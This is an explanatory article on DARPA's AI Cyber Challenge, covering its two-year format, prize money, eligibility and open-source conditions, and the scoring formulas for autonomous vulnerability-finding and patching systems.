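# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC): prizes, rules and competition format

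## How the two-year competition was run

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a prize competition for programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) from August 2023 to August 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Their systems worked on open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on.

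DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS*, the winning AIxCC team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the earlier systems attacked and defended simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. In AIxCC, each system worked alone on real projects and could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

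### What DARPA wanted and what the systems did

DARPA was concerned that people repair software too slowly. Its *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) cites a 2021 estimate that critical vulnerabilities took 205 days on average to fix. The aims listed in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) include new security companies, wider use of AI tools by open-source projects, and at least one program ready for real-world use.

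A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. For example, a library that reads image files might set aside 64 bytes of memory for an image's title and copy the title in without checking its length. A 200-byte title would then overwrite whatever lies next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may be able to take control of the program.

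To expose the flaw, a tester feeds files to the library through a harness, a small program that takes a block of bytes and passes it to one part of the project, here the code that reads titles. Testers usually add a sanitizer, a set of checks that halts the program as soon as it writes where it should not. If the file with the overlong title reliably crashes the library through the harness, that file is a proof of vulnerability (PoV). The patch is a change to the source code, in this case a length check before the copy. A valid patch has to keep the program working, so deleting the title feature would not qualify, even though it would also stop the crash. The flaw would be a synthetic vulnerability if the organisers had removed the length check themselves to set the task, or a zero-day if it had sat unnoticed in the real library.

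A cyber reasoning system (CRS) does all of this without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final, examined the code of all seven finalists. Its authors include competitors and staff of the organiser Kudu Dynamics. Every system ran fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of altered inputs to a harness and check for crashes. Every system also used language models to write patches, and five had the models construct crashing inputs directly.

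*Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), a team member's account, describes how the parts of BugBuster, the entry from the university-led team 42-b3yond-6ug, work together. Fuzzers start as soon as a task arrives, while a language model reads the project and writes short scripts that generate promising inputs for them. Another component reruns each crash to remove false alarms and groups repeats of the same bug. A second language-model component then tries to write a patch, and a final component submits the results.

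### From the launch to the semifinal

The White House launched the competition on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. The original schedule, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), had a qualifying event in spring 2024, up to 20 semifinalists and up to five finalists. By December, DARPA had merged the qualifier into the semifinal to give teams more time for development and had raised the number of places in the final to seven, according to its *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023).

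Small businesses could first compete by submitting a concept white paper. A panel of government experts judged the papers on feasibility, technical soundness, open-source strategy and the quality of the submission (DARPA, 2024). Seven companies won $1 million each on 11 March 2024, and four of them later reached the final. Companies that lost went straight into the open track, where other teams could register until 30 April with a five-page technical plan.

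The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. DARPA had promised up to seven software projects in the programming languages C and Java. It ran nearly 40 systems on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the document-reading tool Apache Tika (DARPA, 2024).

The organisers hid the flaws in each project's history. Programmers record each change to a codebase as a commit. For the semifinal, the organisers replaced the real history with one large initial commit, followed by a series of commits they had written or reworked. Only the later commits were in scope. Some were harmless, and none contained more than one planted flaw. To earn points for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a PoV, identify the commit that had introduced the flaw, and name the sanitizer that would catch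 it. DARPA called the last two items a "proof of understanding". A system could submit a patch for a flaw only after the scoring server had accepted its PoV for that flaw.

Each system ran on a fixed cluster of three machines without internet access. Systems had four hours per challenge and $100 for calls to commercial AI models, according to *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* by Trail of Bits, a security firm that competed. Teams could not use language models they had trained or tuned themselves. DARPA wanted to measure what the partners' general-purpose models could do and to keep common computing resources available to every team, so all requests went through one proxy to an approved list of models.

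Teams had only one short run, so they could not recover from failures. BugBuster scored nothing on one or two of the five projects because it hit build errors that, as lkmidas recalls, the team had never tested for.

### What the organisers changed for the final

The semifinal's project format borrowed ideas from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, but the organisers still had to adapt each project individually, which Zhang and colleagues report took significant engineering. For the final, they adopted the OSS-Fuzz format itself. Projects in that format already have harnesses, build instructions and sanitizer settings, so a system that can handle one project can start on the next in the same way. The format also suited DARPA's wish for practical tools, since maintainers of important projects already use it. Google's OSS-Fuzz team was involved from early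 on, helping the organisers plan the challenges and trying out the competition with its own system (Google, 2024).

The competition's scope narrowed over time. In 2023 the organisers had hoped to include many programming languages, according to lkmidas. They limited the semifinal to C and Java, and also dropped the Linux kernel for the final.

With seven teams to support instead of 42, the organisers could also give each team more freedom. They replaced the fixed cluster with a subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and let each team decide how to spend its budget. A team could rent hundreds of machines for fuzzing one hour and release them the next, or pay for graphics processors to run a custom model, which the final allowed under certain conditions. Trail of Bits welcomed the change as a step from academic prototypes towards practical security tools. But the change also moved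 considerable risk onto the teams, because each now had to build a large distributed system that would run for days without human intervention.

The teams practiced in three unscored exhibition rounds. The settings below come from Kim and colleagues, and the number of challenges in the final comes from Zhang and colleagues. The time limits depend on whether a challenge is a delta-scan, in which a system examines one change to the code, or a full-scan, in which it examines the whole codebase.

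| Round | Opened (2025) | Challenges | Most at once | Time per delta-scan | Time per full-scan | Cloud budget | Language-model budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1 | 1 April | 2 | 2 | 48 hours | none set | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Exhibition 2 | 6 May | 15 | 4 | 8 hours | 24 hours | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Exhibition 3 | 5 June | 30 | 8 | 6 hours | 12 hours | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Final | 26 June | 53 | 8 | 6 hours | 12 hours | $85,000 | $50,000 |

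Practice in the exhibition rounds exposed problems in BugBuster. In the first round, some of its fuzzers stopped halfway because their stock of saved inputs had grown too large to compress and unpack. In the second, the system hit the AI providers' rate limits, and its internal messaging software crashed under the load. The team changed its design after each round and decided to favour simple, stable methods over new ones.

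### One challenge in the final, step by step

A challenge in the final began when the organisers' server sent a task to every system through a programming interface. The task specified the type of challenge and the deadline. It came with two archives, one holding the project's source code and the other the OSS-Fuzz tooling needed to build and run it. For a delta-scan, the system also received a diff, a file that lists the lines a change adds and removes. Zhang and colleagues compare a full-scan to the check developers might run before publishing a new release, and a delta-scan to one they might run when merging someone's proposed change.

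In a full-scan, any flaw counted if a harness could reach it and trigger a crash. In a delta-scan, a flaw counted only if the crash was impossible before the change and possible after it, but the faulty code itself could be old. DARPA gave the example of a change to configuration settings. Suppose the image library contains a badly written decoder for an obsolete format, and no input can reach it because it is switched off in the settings. If a change to one line of the settings switches the decoder on, its flaw becomes a valid target, even though the decoder's own code hasn't changed. A system that inspected only the changed lines would miss the flaw, so systems also had to work out which other parts of the program the change had brought into use.

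The system could then make four kinds of submission before the deadline:

- A PoV consisted of the crashing input, the name of the harness and the build settings, including the sanitizer where one applied.
- A patch was a diff against the challenge's source code. It could alter only C or Java code, depending on the project, and it could not remove a crash by editing the harness or pass the functional tests by rewriting them. Unlike in the semifinal, a system could submit a patch without having found a PoV first.
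- A SARIF assessment was a verdict on somebody else's bug report. SARIF is a standard format in which code-analysis tools describe suspected flaws. During a challenge the organisers might send a report in this format, without a PoV and with no guarantee that it was right, and the system had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" and give a written reason.
- A bundle linked submissions that concerned the same vulnerability, for example a PoV and the patch that fixed it. Systems could revise or delete their bundles until time ran out.

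Submissions were checked in three phases. The server first confirmed within moments that a submission was complete and properly formed, and returned a tracking number. The organisers' machines then tried to reproduce the crash for a PoV; for a patch, they applied it, rebuilt the project and ran the functional tests. During this phase, the competing system could check the status of its submission and adjust its work. After the round, the results went through further automatic checks and human review, because a patch can pass every test and still be a poor repair.

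Teams could lose valid PoVs if their own checks differed slightly from the organisers'. One planted flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would have accepted a PoV for this flaw, but Zhang and colleagues found that systems which tested the input only once had discarded valid PoVs.

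### Budgets, network limits and autonomy

Each team had to have its system installed and reporting a healthy status by the time a round opened. DARPA then revoked the team's access to its own cloud subscription and restored it within seven days after the round closed. During the round, nobody on the team could restart a crashed machine or correct a wrong setting. If an unforeseen problem arose on the organisers' side, DARPA could decide the matter itself or ask the team leaders to vote on a list of options.

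The systems' internet access was limited to the competition server, the approved commercial language models, and whatever resources they needed to build and run the harnesses. The guide barred outside computing power unless the organisers had approved it.

Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models in the scored round. If a system used up either budget, its later submissions did not count, so teams had to ration their spending without knowing how many hard challenges were still to come. Team Atlanta set aside a fifth of its cloud budget for running costs and divided the rest among challenges as they arrived. Zhang and colleagues found that no team used up either budget. The organisers also had to negotiate rate limits with Anthropic that were more than four times the standard ones, because the standard limits would not have supported so many challenges at once.

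### The size of the final

The scored round ran for 142.7 hours, or almost six days, in seven phases. It had 48 scored challenges (32 delta-scans and 16 full-scans) drawn from 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged in size from the photo-metadata library libexif, with about 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, and sent out 13 SARIF reports, five of which were wrong. Some challenges had no planted vulnerabilities and were used only to look for zero-days.

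Five further challenges were unscored and came without harnesses, so a system had to write its own before it could test anything. DARPA included them to study a harder and more realistic task, since much real software has no harness.

Published figures for the final differ a little. Kim and colleagues list 55 challenges, the later study lists 53, and lkmidas recalls 60 tasks. DARPA first announced 70 planted vulnerabilities, then corrected the number to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues' counts are the safest to use because they come from the organisers' database.

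Accounts also differ on where the flaws came from. In *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025), written during the round, Trail of Bits said that many were real historic vulnerabilities that the organisers had put back into the code. According to the later study, the organisers wrote most of them by hand and used old flaws only as inspiration, because a language model might have seen a published vulnerability and its fix during training. A system using that model could then have scored from memory.

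The round ended in early July, and the organisers reviewed the submissions over the following weeks. DARPA named Team Atlanta the winner on 8 August 2025 at DEF CON, with Trail of Bits second and Theori, a team from the US and South Korea, third.

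## Prize money and the conditions for receiving it

DARPA split $29.5 million in cash prizes across three stages. Under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each for a written proposal, and up to seven teams could win $2 million each in the semifinal. The top three teams in the final would receive $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA later named a winner for every prize.

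### How the prize pool grew

The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) lists $18.5 million in prizes at the August 2023 launch. That sum fits the original plan of five $2 million semifinal prizes and $8.5 million for the final. The White House listed another $7 million for small businesses separately because it was meant as research funding, not prize money. DARPA (2023) planned to choose up to seven companies through Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme that funds research by small companies.

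DARPA extended the deadline for these proposals, reopened applications in October, and in December replaced the scheme with a prize contest. Companies that had already applied could reuse their material. DARPA also announced two extra places in the final, each with a $2 million semifinal prize. The $4 million for these prizes and the $7 million for the small-business contest brought the total to $29.5 million. Only the $4 million was new money, since small businesses had been due to receive the $7 million from the start.

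The health research agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to helping teams bring their systems into use. DARPA still gave the prize total as $29.5 million in the Rules it issued later that month, and again after the semifinal, so ARPA-H's money most likely helped pay for prizes that DARPA had already promised. However, DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) credits ARPA-H with expanding the prize pool.

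### What each team won

DARPA published a list of winners at each stage. The totals in the table are calculated from those lists, in millions of dollars.

| Team | Small-business prize | Semifinal prize | Final prize | Total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | – | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Trail of Bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Theori | – | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shellphish | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
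| Lacrosse | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| Zellic | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| VERSATIL | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| PANACEA | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| **All teams** | **7** | **14** | **8.5** | **29.5** |

Trail of Bits came second in the final but won as much overall as Team Atlanta because it had also won a small-business prize. Lacrosse finished last of the seven finalists but won $1 million more overall than Fuzzing Brain, which finished fourth.

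DARPA had awarded $21 million, or 71% of the prize money, before the final began. All seven semifinal winners received the same amount regardless of rank. The early awards gave the finalists money to develop their systems for another year, but left less than a third of the pool to reward performance in the final.

### Donated credits and money added later

Teams also received credits for computing and language models, which they could spend only on the competition. These credits are not part of the $29.5 million. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per team from each company, according to DARPA. The organisers gave each finalist a further $100,000 for cloud computing during development, separate from its cloud budget for the scored round.

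When DARPA and ARPA-H announced the winners, they added $1.4 million in prizes for finalists that applied their systems to software used in critical infrastructure. Each of the seven finalists could earn up to $200,000. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that the limit was $10,000 per software project, so a team had to work on at least 20 projects to earn the full amount. The scheme ended in March 2026 with $830,000 awarded.

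This later money may explain why some accounts give a larger total. Helen Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts the pot at $30.5 million without breaking it down. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped report the real flaws from the final to the affected projects. Adding the full $1.4 million to the original pool gives $30.9 million and adding only the $830,000 gives $30.33 million, so neither sum matches Woeste's figure.

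### The small-business contest

Companies could enter the small-business contest from 13 December 2023 to 15 January 2024. Each entrant had to be a private company with its main place of business in the United States and meet the government's size limit for small research and development firms. It also had to be in the federal register of contractors or agree to join it.

Each company submitted a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages describing the cyber reasoning system it intended to build. The judges used these weights:

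| Part of the submission | Weight | What DARPA asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 35% | Reasons to believe that the system would work, such as past projects or research results |
| Technical approach | 35% | Objectives, ways to measure progress, risks and a plan |
| Open-source strategy | 10% | The intended licence, any parts the company would not have to publish, and the risks |
| Abstract | 10% | A summary of the technical concept |
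| Quality and completeness | 10% | – |

The judges came from organizations such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, ARPA-H and the Pentagon's research and engineering office, according to DARPA (2024). They had to disclose any conflicts of interest and sign nondisclosure agreements before reading the papers.

A company could win $1 million without showing that it had a working system. DARPA scheduled the payments for 18 March 2024, about four months before teams had to submit their systems for the semifinal, so the prizes could pay for development. The winners had no advantage in later scoring, since DARPA ranked all teams by the same criteria.

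Four of the seven winners reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 teams. The results don't show whether the judges were good at spotting strong teams or the $1 million made those teams stronger, though Team Atlanta won the competition without receiving that money.

### Who could enter

The conditions below come from version 5 of the Rules, dated 29 March 2024, the latest known version. DARPA's guide to the final, revised in June 2025, still quotes version 5's open-source clause word for word. A later version may have existed, because the guide refers teams to the Rules for the exact dates of the final's rounds, and version 5 does not give them.

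An entrant could be one person or a team representing a university, a company or a group of individuals. Every entrant had to include at least one US citizen or permanent resident. Each named an administrative official, who had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, and a technical leader, who could be of any nationality. Both had to speak English, and one person could fill both roles. Any company or university that formally backed a team had to be a US entity.

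Other team members could come from anywhere, and people under 18 could take part with a parent's permission. The winning team, for example, included experts from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH.

DARPA excluded several groups:

- Government bodies of any country could not enter or sponsor a team, and their employees could not take part as part of their job. US military personnel and civil servants could compete in their own time if the work had nothing to do with their official duties.
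- DARPA's employees and support contractors could not enter, and neither could their spouses, dependents or other members of their households.
- The exclusion also covered the judges and anyone else whom DARPA paid to work on the competition.
- The AI companies and other organisations with formal agreements to support the competition could not enter, and nor could their employees as part of their work.
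- People and organisations under US Treasury sanctions were ineligible.

Teams also had to be independent of one another, with no shared members, sponsors or technical methods. An existing organisation could have people on more than one team if the teams did not collaborate or share its sponsorship, but an organisation formed for the competition could enter only once.

### Conditions for payment

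To win a prize in the semifinal or the final, a team needed a high rank, a score above zero, and a system that outperformed the best publicly available technology for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The last requirement kept DARPA from paying millions of dollars for technology that was already publicly available. DARPA did not say in the Rules which tools it would compare the systems with, or how it would compare them.

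Teams also had to submit a technical report on their system's design. To accept a semifinal prize, a team had to give DARPA all the source code and other files needed to build and run its system, and promise to publish it after the final. Finalists then had to do the same for their final system and submit a detailed plan for releasing both systems.

The government accepted no liability to pay, even to a team that met every condition, unless Congress had provided the funds and they were available to DARPA. DARPA paid prizes in US dollars to the organisation or person registered as the team's main contact, and took no responsibility for how the team divided the money.

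### Grounds for disqualification

DARPA could disqualify a team for attacking another competitor's network, tampering with the scoring system, sabotaging or misusing the organisers' equipment, or intimidating anyone. It could also disqualify a team for violating "the spirit of the competition", which gave it wide discretion. Teams needed written clearance for any system built for a purpose other than finding and fixing flaws in the challenges.

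The guide to the final clarified what that meant for teams. Its first example concerns patches that hide a flaw without repairing it. A program written in C calls a function named `free` to give back a block of memory it has requested. In a double free, it gives back the same block twice, which can corrupt its record of which memory is in use. Deleting every call to `free` would stop the resulting crash, but the program would never give back any memory, and a server running for weeks could eventually run out. A proper repair would prevent only the second call.

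DARPA also ruled out patches that moved faulty code into a separate process so that the sanitizer would not detect the crash. In Java projects, a patch could not block an attack by adding or changing a Security Manager, a component that restricts what a program may do.

Several other examples concern ways of finding planted flaws without analysing the software. The challenges came from public projects, so a system with a copy of the original code could have compared the two versions to find the organisers' changes. DARPA barred this, along with attempts to recognise the organisers' programming style and models that worked as lookup tables, matching known projects to known vulnerabilities. Such shortcuts could have earned points, but they would not help a maintainer find flaws that nobody had planted.

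Teams could ask the organisers in advance whether a strategy was acceptable. That mattered because DARPA could add new rules at any time, and its examples covered conduct both before and during the final. All seven finalists appear on the final scoreboard, so DARPA does not seem to have disqualified any of them.

### What teams had to publish

DARPA's main condition for the prize money was that finalists make their systems open source. The requirement covered the semifinal and final versions, including all source code and any models a team had made for the competition. Teams had two weeks after the final to publish them. A team that refused faced disqualification, and DARPA, which already had the teams' code, could release the system itself.

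Teams did not have to publish intellectual property that existed before the competition's official kickoff on 29 March 2024, or commercial products that their systems relied on. The first exemption could cover work from the seven months between the announcement and the kickoff. The second covered the commercial language models that the systems used. Anyone who downloads Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, still needs an account with at least one model provider, according to the company's *Buttercup is now open-source!*.

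Applicants for the small-business prize had to describe an open-source strategy, but it became binding only if they advanced past the semifinal. Zellic, VERSATIL and PANACEA did not advance, so DARPA could not require them to release the systems that their $1 million prizes had supported.

Finalists could choose any licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used definition of open source and decides which licences meet it. DARPA gave the MIT License as an example. It allows anyone to use, copy, change, distribute and sell the software free of charge, as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text with any copy or substantial part of it. The software comes without a warranty, and its authors accept no liability for damage. Under the MIT License, a company may build a finalist's code into a commercial product and keep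 its own additions secret, whereas some other OSI-approved licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code too.

### Rules for custom models

Teams that trained or adapted their own language models for the final also had to get the organisers' approval at least seven days before a round opened, and run the model on Azure. They had to publish the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers it learns during training, which determine how it responds).

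Teams could keep their training data private, but the organisers had to be able to obtain it. A team could include the data in its submission, document where to find it, or supply a program that downloaded it. The team also had to provide its data preparation scripts and describe the computing power needed, so that the organisers could retrain the model and check that it was what the team claimed.

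If a team published its model's weights but not the training data, outsiders could run the model or train it further, but they could not rebuild it from scratch or check what it had learned from. DARPA still asked teams to choose a licence that allowed others to use and reproduce the model. It suggested OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models, and strongly encouraged teams to publish their data.

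### When the finalists released their systems

Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits published their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the ceremony slides by DARPA's competition manager, Andrew Carney, gives scheduled release dates of 10 August for Fuzzing Brain and 24 August for 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. Because 24 August was two weeks after the DEF CON convention ended, DARPA seems to have counted the deadline from the end of the convention, not from the announcement of the winners.

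Five systems were available when ARPA-H published *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, and the other two were due in the following weeks. Fuzzing Brain therefore probably met the deadline. 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse are known only to have released their systems by 22 September, when DARPA reported that all seven were public. DARPA's *Open Source Archive* now links to the semifinal and final versions of every finalist's system.

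The rule did not require teams to maintain what they published or make it easy to use elsewhere. Trail of Bits warned that it was not maintaining its two competition versions of Buttercup, which were designed to work with DARPA servers that had since shut down. It also released a third version that runs on an ordinary laptop.

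## How finding and patching vulnerabilities earned points

In both the semifinal and the final, DARPA gave more points for patching a vulnerability than for finding one, but the scoring formula changed considerably between the two rounds.

### The semifinal formula

For the semifinal, DARPA calculated a single score for each team:

Team score = DM × AM × f(VDS, PRS)

The vulnerability discovery score (VDS) was the number of flaws a system had proved, and the program repair score (PRS) was the number it had patched. A patch counted only if it stopped the crash and passed every functional test. The function f combined the two totals:

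f = α × log₁₀(1 + VDS/α) + β × PRS

α and β are constants that DARPA set before the round. Because of the logarithm, each extra flaw found added less than the one before, while every patch added the same amount. In an example from the first draft of the scoring rules, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), a system that found every flaw and patched none would score 16.6 out of 50, less than one that found and patched a quarter of them.

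The diversity multiplier (DM) rewarded systems that handled many classes of weakness, such as buffer overflows:

DM = 1 + [log(1 + classes found) + log(1 + classes patched)] / [2 × log(1 + all classes)]

The semifinal score multiplier, which depended on the classes of vulnerabilities found and patched, ranged from 1 to 2. According to lkmidas, BugBuster found flaws in four of the semifinal's eight classes and patched flaws in two. If DARPA counted those same classes, BugBuster's multiplier was about 1.62.

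The accuracy multiplier (AM) started at 1 and fell along an S-shaped curve as a team's errors accumulated over the whole event. It penalized what DARPA (2023) called "spamming guesses into the system". Reporting a flaw twice counted as an error, as did submitting a second patch for it.

### How public comments changed the draft

DARPA invited comments on the draft until 15 January 2024. Trail of Bits raised four concerns in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024).

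The first problem was that language models might have memorised the flaws. DARPA's sample challenge put a flaw disclosed in 2021 back into the Linux kernel, and commercial models had almost certainly seen such flaws in training. DARPA then limited flaws modelled on existing ones to less than a third of those planted for the semifinal. Trail of Bits also wanted DARPA to keep at least 65% of the projects secret so that teams could not tune their systems to them. DARPA still named the Linux kernel and Jenkins before the semifinal, but disclosed no projects before the final.

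The company's third worry was that DARPA might reject valid PoVs over labels. For example, an out-of-bounds write is also an "out-of-bounds buffer operation", and a system could lose its points by naming the wrong one of two closely related sanitizers. DARPA still required systems to name the right sanitizer in the semifinal. In the final, a PoV still had to specify a sanitizer where one applied, but it could score even if the crash did not come from a sanitizer. Trail of Bits also pointed out that a patch could score even if it made the program too slow to use. DARPA never made speed part of the score, though for the final it considered recognising patches that had little effect on performance, without giving them extra points.

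The revised guide also simplified patch scoring. The draft would have given half marks to a patch that broke one feature and a fifth of the marks to one that broke two. It also offered a 5% bonus for passing a linter, a program that checks code for style and common mistakes. DARPA replaced the partial marks with pass or fail and dropped the bonus so that teams would concentrate on finding and fixing flaws.

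### Why the final accepted patches without a PoV

The revision kept the rule that a patch had to target a vulnerability the same system had already proved. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a design flaw because it disadvantaged systems that were strong at patching but weak at finding vulnerabilities. Together, the semifinal teams found 22 of the 59 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15. No team could earn points for patching the 37 that nobody found.

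In the final, a patch could earn points if it fixed any flaw for which a valid PoV existed, whether the PoV came from the same system, a rival or the organisers. In the image-library example, a system could find the missing length check by reading the code, add the check and earn the patch points without producing a file that caused a crash.

### The final's formula and point values

DARPA scored each challenge separately in the final and added up the results:

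Challenge score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)

VDS and PRS again covered finding and patching. The SARIF assessment score (SAS) covered teams' verdicts on the organisers' bug reports, and the bundle score (BDL) covered the links teams made between submissions. DARPA dropped the diversity multiplier and relied on the mix of challenges to reward systems that could handle different kinds of software.

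The values below follow from the formulas in version 2 of the guide, which applied to the scored round.

| Correct submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| SARIF assessment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle of PoV and patch | 4 | 2 |
| Bundle of PoV and SARIF report | 1 | 1 |
| Bundle of patch and SARIF report | 2 | 2 |
| Bundle of all three | 7 | 5 |

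According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights reflect how much work each submission saves a developer. A patch earns more than a PoV because it fixes the flaw rather than only proving that it exists. A SARIF verdict earns least because it only judges someone else's report. Correctly linking everything about one flaw saves the most time in sorting through reports, and linking it incorrectly wastes the most.

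DARPA (2025) described patching a vulnerability as worth three times as much as finding one. Bundles increased the advantage of doing both. A system could earn at most 2 points for a PoV alone, but up to 12 for a PoV, a patch and a bundle linking them.

A single vulnerability could earn at most 16 points: 2 for the PoV, 6 for the patch, 1 for the SARIF assessment and 7 for the bundle. Only eight of the organisers' SARIF reports described real flaws, so the maximum for most vulnerabilities was 12. lkmidas values a patch at 5 points, but it is 6 in both versions of the guide.

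### How a bundle could lose points

A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half their combined value, plus 3 points if it also included the matching SARIF report. If any link in the bundle was wrong, the system lost half the combined value instead. Zhang and colleagues put the maximum loss at 7 points, but under the guide's formula it was 4, because the SARIF bonus fell to zero in a wrong bundle.

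This made SARIF reports risky to add. If a system had submitted a PoV and a patch at the very start and linked them correctly, the bundle was worth 4 points. Adding the right report would raise that to 7, while adding the wrong one would lower it to −4. Leaving aside the effect on accuracy, adding a report raised the expected score only if the system was at least 73% sure of the match.

Each vulnerability and each patch could count in only one scoring bundle, so a patch that repaired two flaws earned only one bundle bonus.

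### The time multiplier

The value of a PoV or patch fell steadily during the challenge. DARPA multiplied it by:

τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A patch lost half a point for every hour the system waited in a six-hour delta-scan, and a quarter of a point per hour in a 12-hour full-scan. Timing for a SARIF assessment started when the report arrived, so a late report did not put the systems at a disadvantage. Bundles were not timed separately, but the half-value part of their score shrank if the PoV or patch had come late.

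### The accuracy multiplier

DARPA calculated accuracy separately for each challenge, so a run of errors on one project did not reduce the score on another. The multiplier was:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. DARPA had used a harsher curve, 1 − (r − 1)², in the guide's first version, DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), published in March. The calculated penalties compare as follows:

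| Share of accurate submissions (r) | Points lost, version 1 | Points lost, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 75% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 40% | 36% | 13% |
| 25% | 56% | 32% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% |

Not every failed submission counted as inaccurate:

| Submission | Accurate | Inaccurate | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | The one that scores for each flaw | No reproducible crash | Duplicates; crashes caused only by a fault in the harness |
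| Patch | Chosen for scoring | Does not apply or build, fixes no known flaw, breaks the patch rules, or is not chosen for scoring | Applies and builds but fails the functional tests |
| SARIF assessment | The last one, if correct | Wrong, or replaced by a later one | – |
| Bundle | Correct and not a duplicate | Wrong or duplicate | – |

DARPA also ignored badly formatted submissions and errors on its own servers. It excused patches that failed the functional tests because developers routinely revise a patch after seeing test results, and a system might not have been able to run the tests itself.

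DARPA published version 2 on 6 June 2025, 20 days before the scored round. It softened the curve, stopped counting duplicate PoVs as errors, and began counting correct SARIF assessments as accurate submissions. The point values stayed the same. lkmidas recalls that the final rulings on duplicates and accuracy came when BugBuster was almost complete. The team added two components to handle the rulings close to the submission deadline and had little time to test them.

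### Duplicates and patch selection

Two PoVs were duplicates if they triggered the same underlying flaw, even if the crashes looked different. The organisers compared the crashes and used their own patches to tell flaws apart. Only a system's last PoV for each flaw scored, so a system that proved a flaw at the start and sent another PoV for it at the deadline would have cut its award from 2 points to 1. All seven systems tried to filter out repeats and submitted each new PoV as soon as they had it.

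Duplicate patches lowered scores more because they also reduced accuracy, and they were harder to define because one patch can repair several flaws. After each challenge, the organisers chose a set of patches from each system's submissions, giving priority to specific patches, then to the smallest set that fixed the most flaws, and then to the most recent submissions. If a system submitted one patch for flaw A, another for flaw B and a third for both, the organisers would presumably have scored the first two and counted the third as inaccurate. A patch earned the same 6 points however many flaws it fixed, so separate repairs earned more than a combined one. DARPA has since released the software that calculated the scores.

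Under version 1, a later patch that repaired only flaws the system had already fixed counted as a duplicate and scored nothing. Version 2 let a system replace a weak patch with a better one, with some loss of accuracy and time.

Four teams had their systems look for the smallest set of patches that would stop every crash they had found. Shellphish's system waited at least an hour before submitting, which lowered each patch's score by half a point in a six-hour challenge but gave it time to find out that one patch stopped several crashes. BugBuster tested the patches for different crashes against each other's PoVs. If two patches each stopped the other's crash, it treated them as duplicates and submitted only one.

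### Why a patch had to withstand rivals' PoVs

In the 2023 draft, DARPA said it would not use one team's test cases to assess another. It reversed this for the final, where a patch had to stop every valid PoV for a flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers.

Suppose a system patches the image library to reject titles longer than 100 bytes. The patch stops the system's own PoV, which has a 200-byte title, but the library reserves only 64 bytes for the title, so a rival's file with an 80-byte title still causes an overflow. Unless the patch fixed another flaw, it would earn nothing and count as inaccurate. A limit of 64 bytes would stop both files.

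Testing a patch against rival teams' proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) was stricter than using one team's PoVs alone. A system could not see its rivals' PoVs or find out during the challenge whether its patch would withstand them, so most systems tested their patches against several of their own PoVs before submitting.

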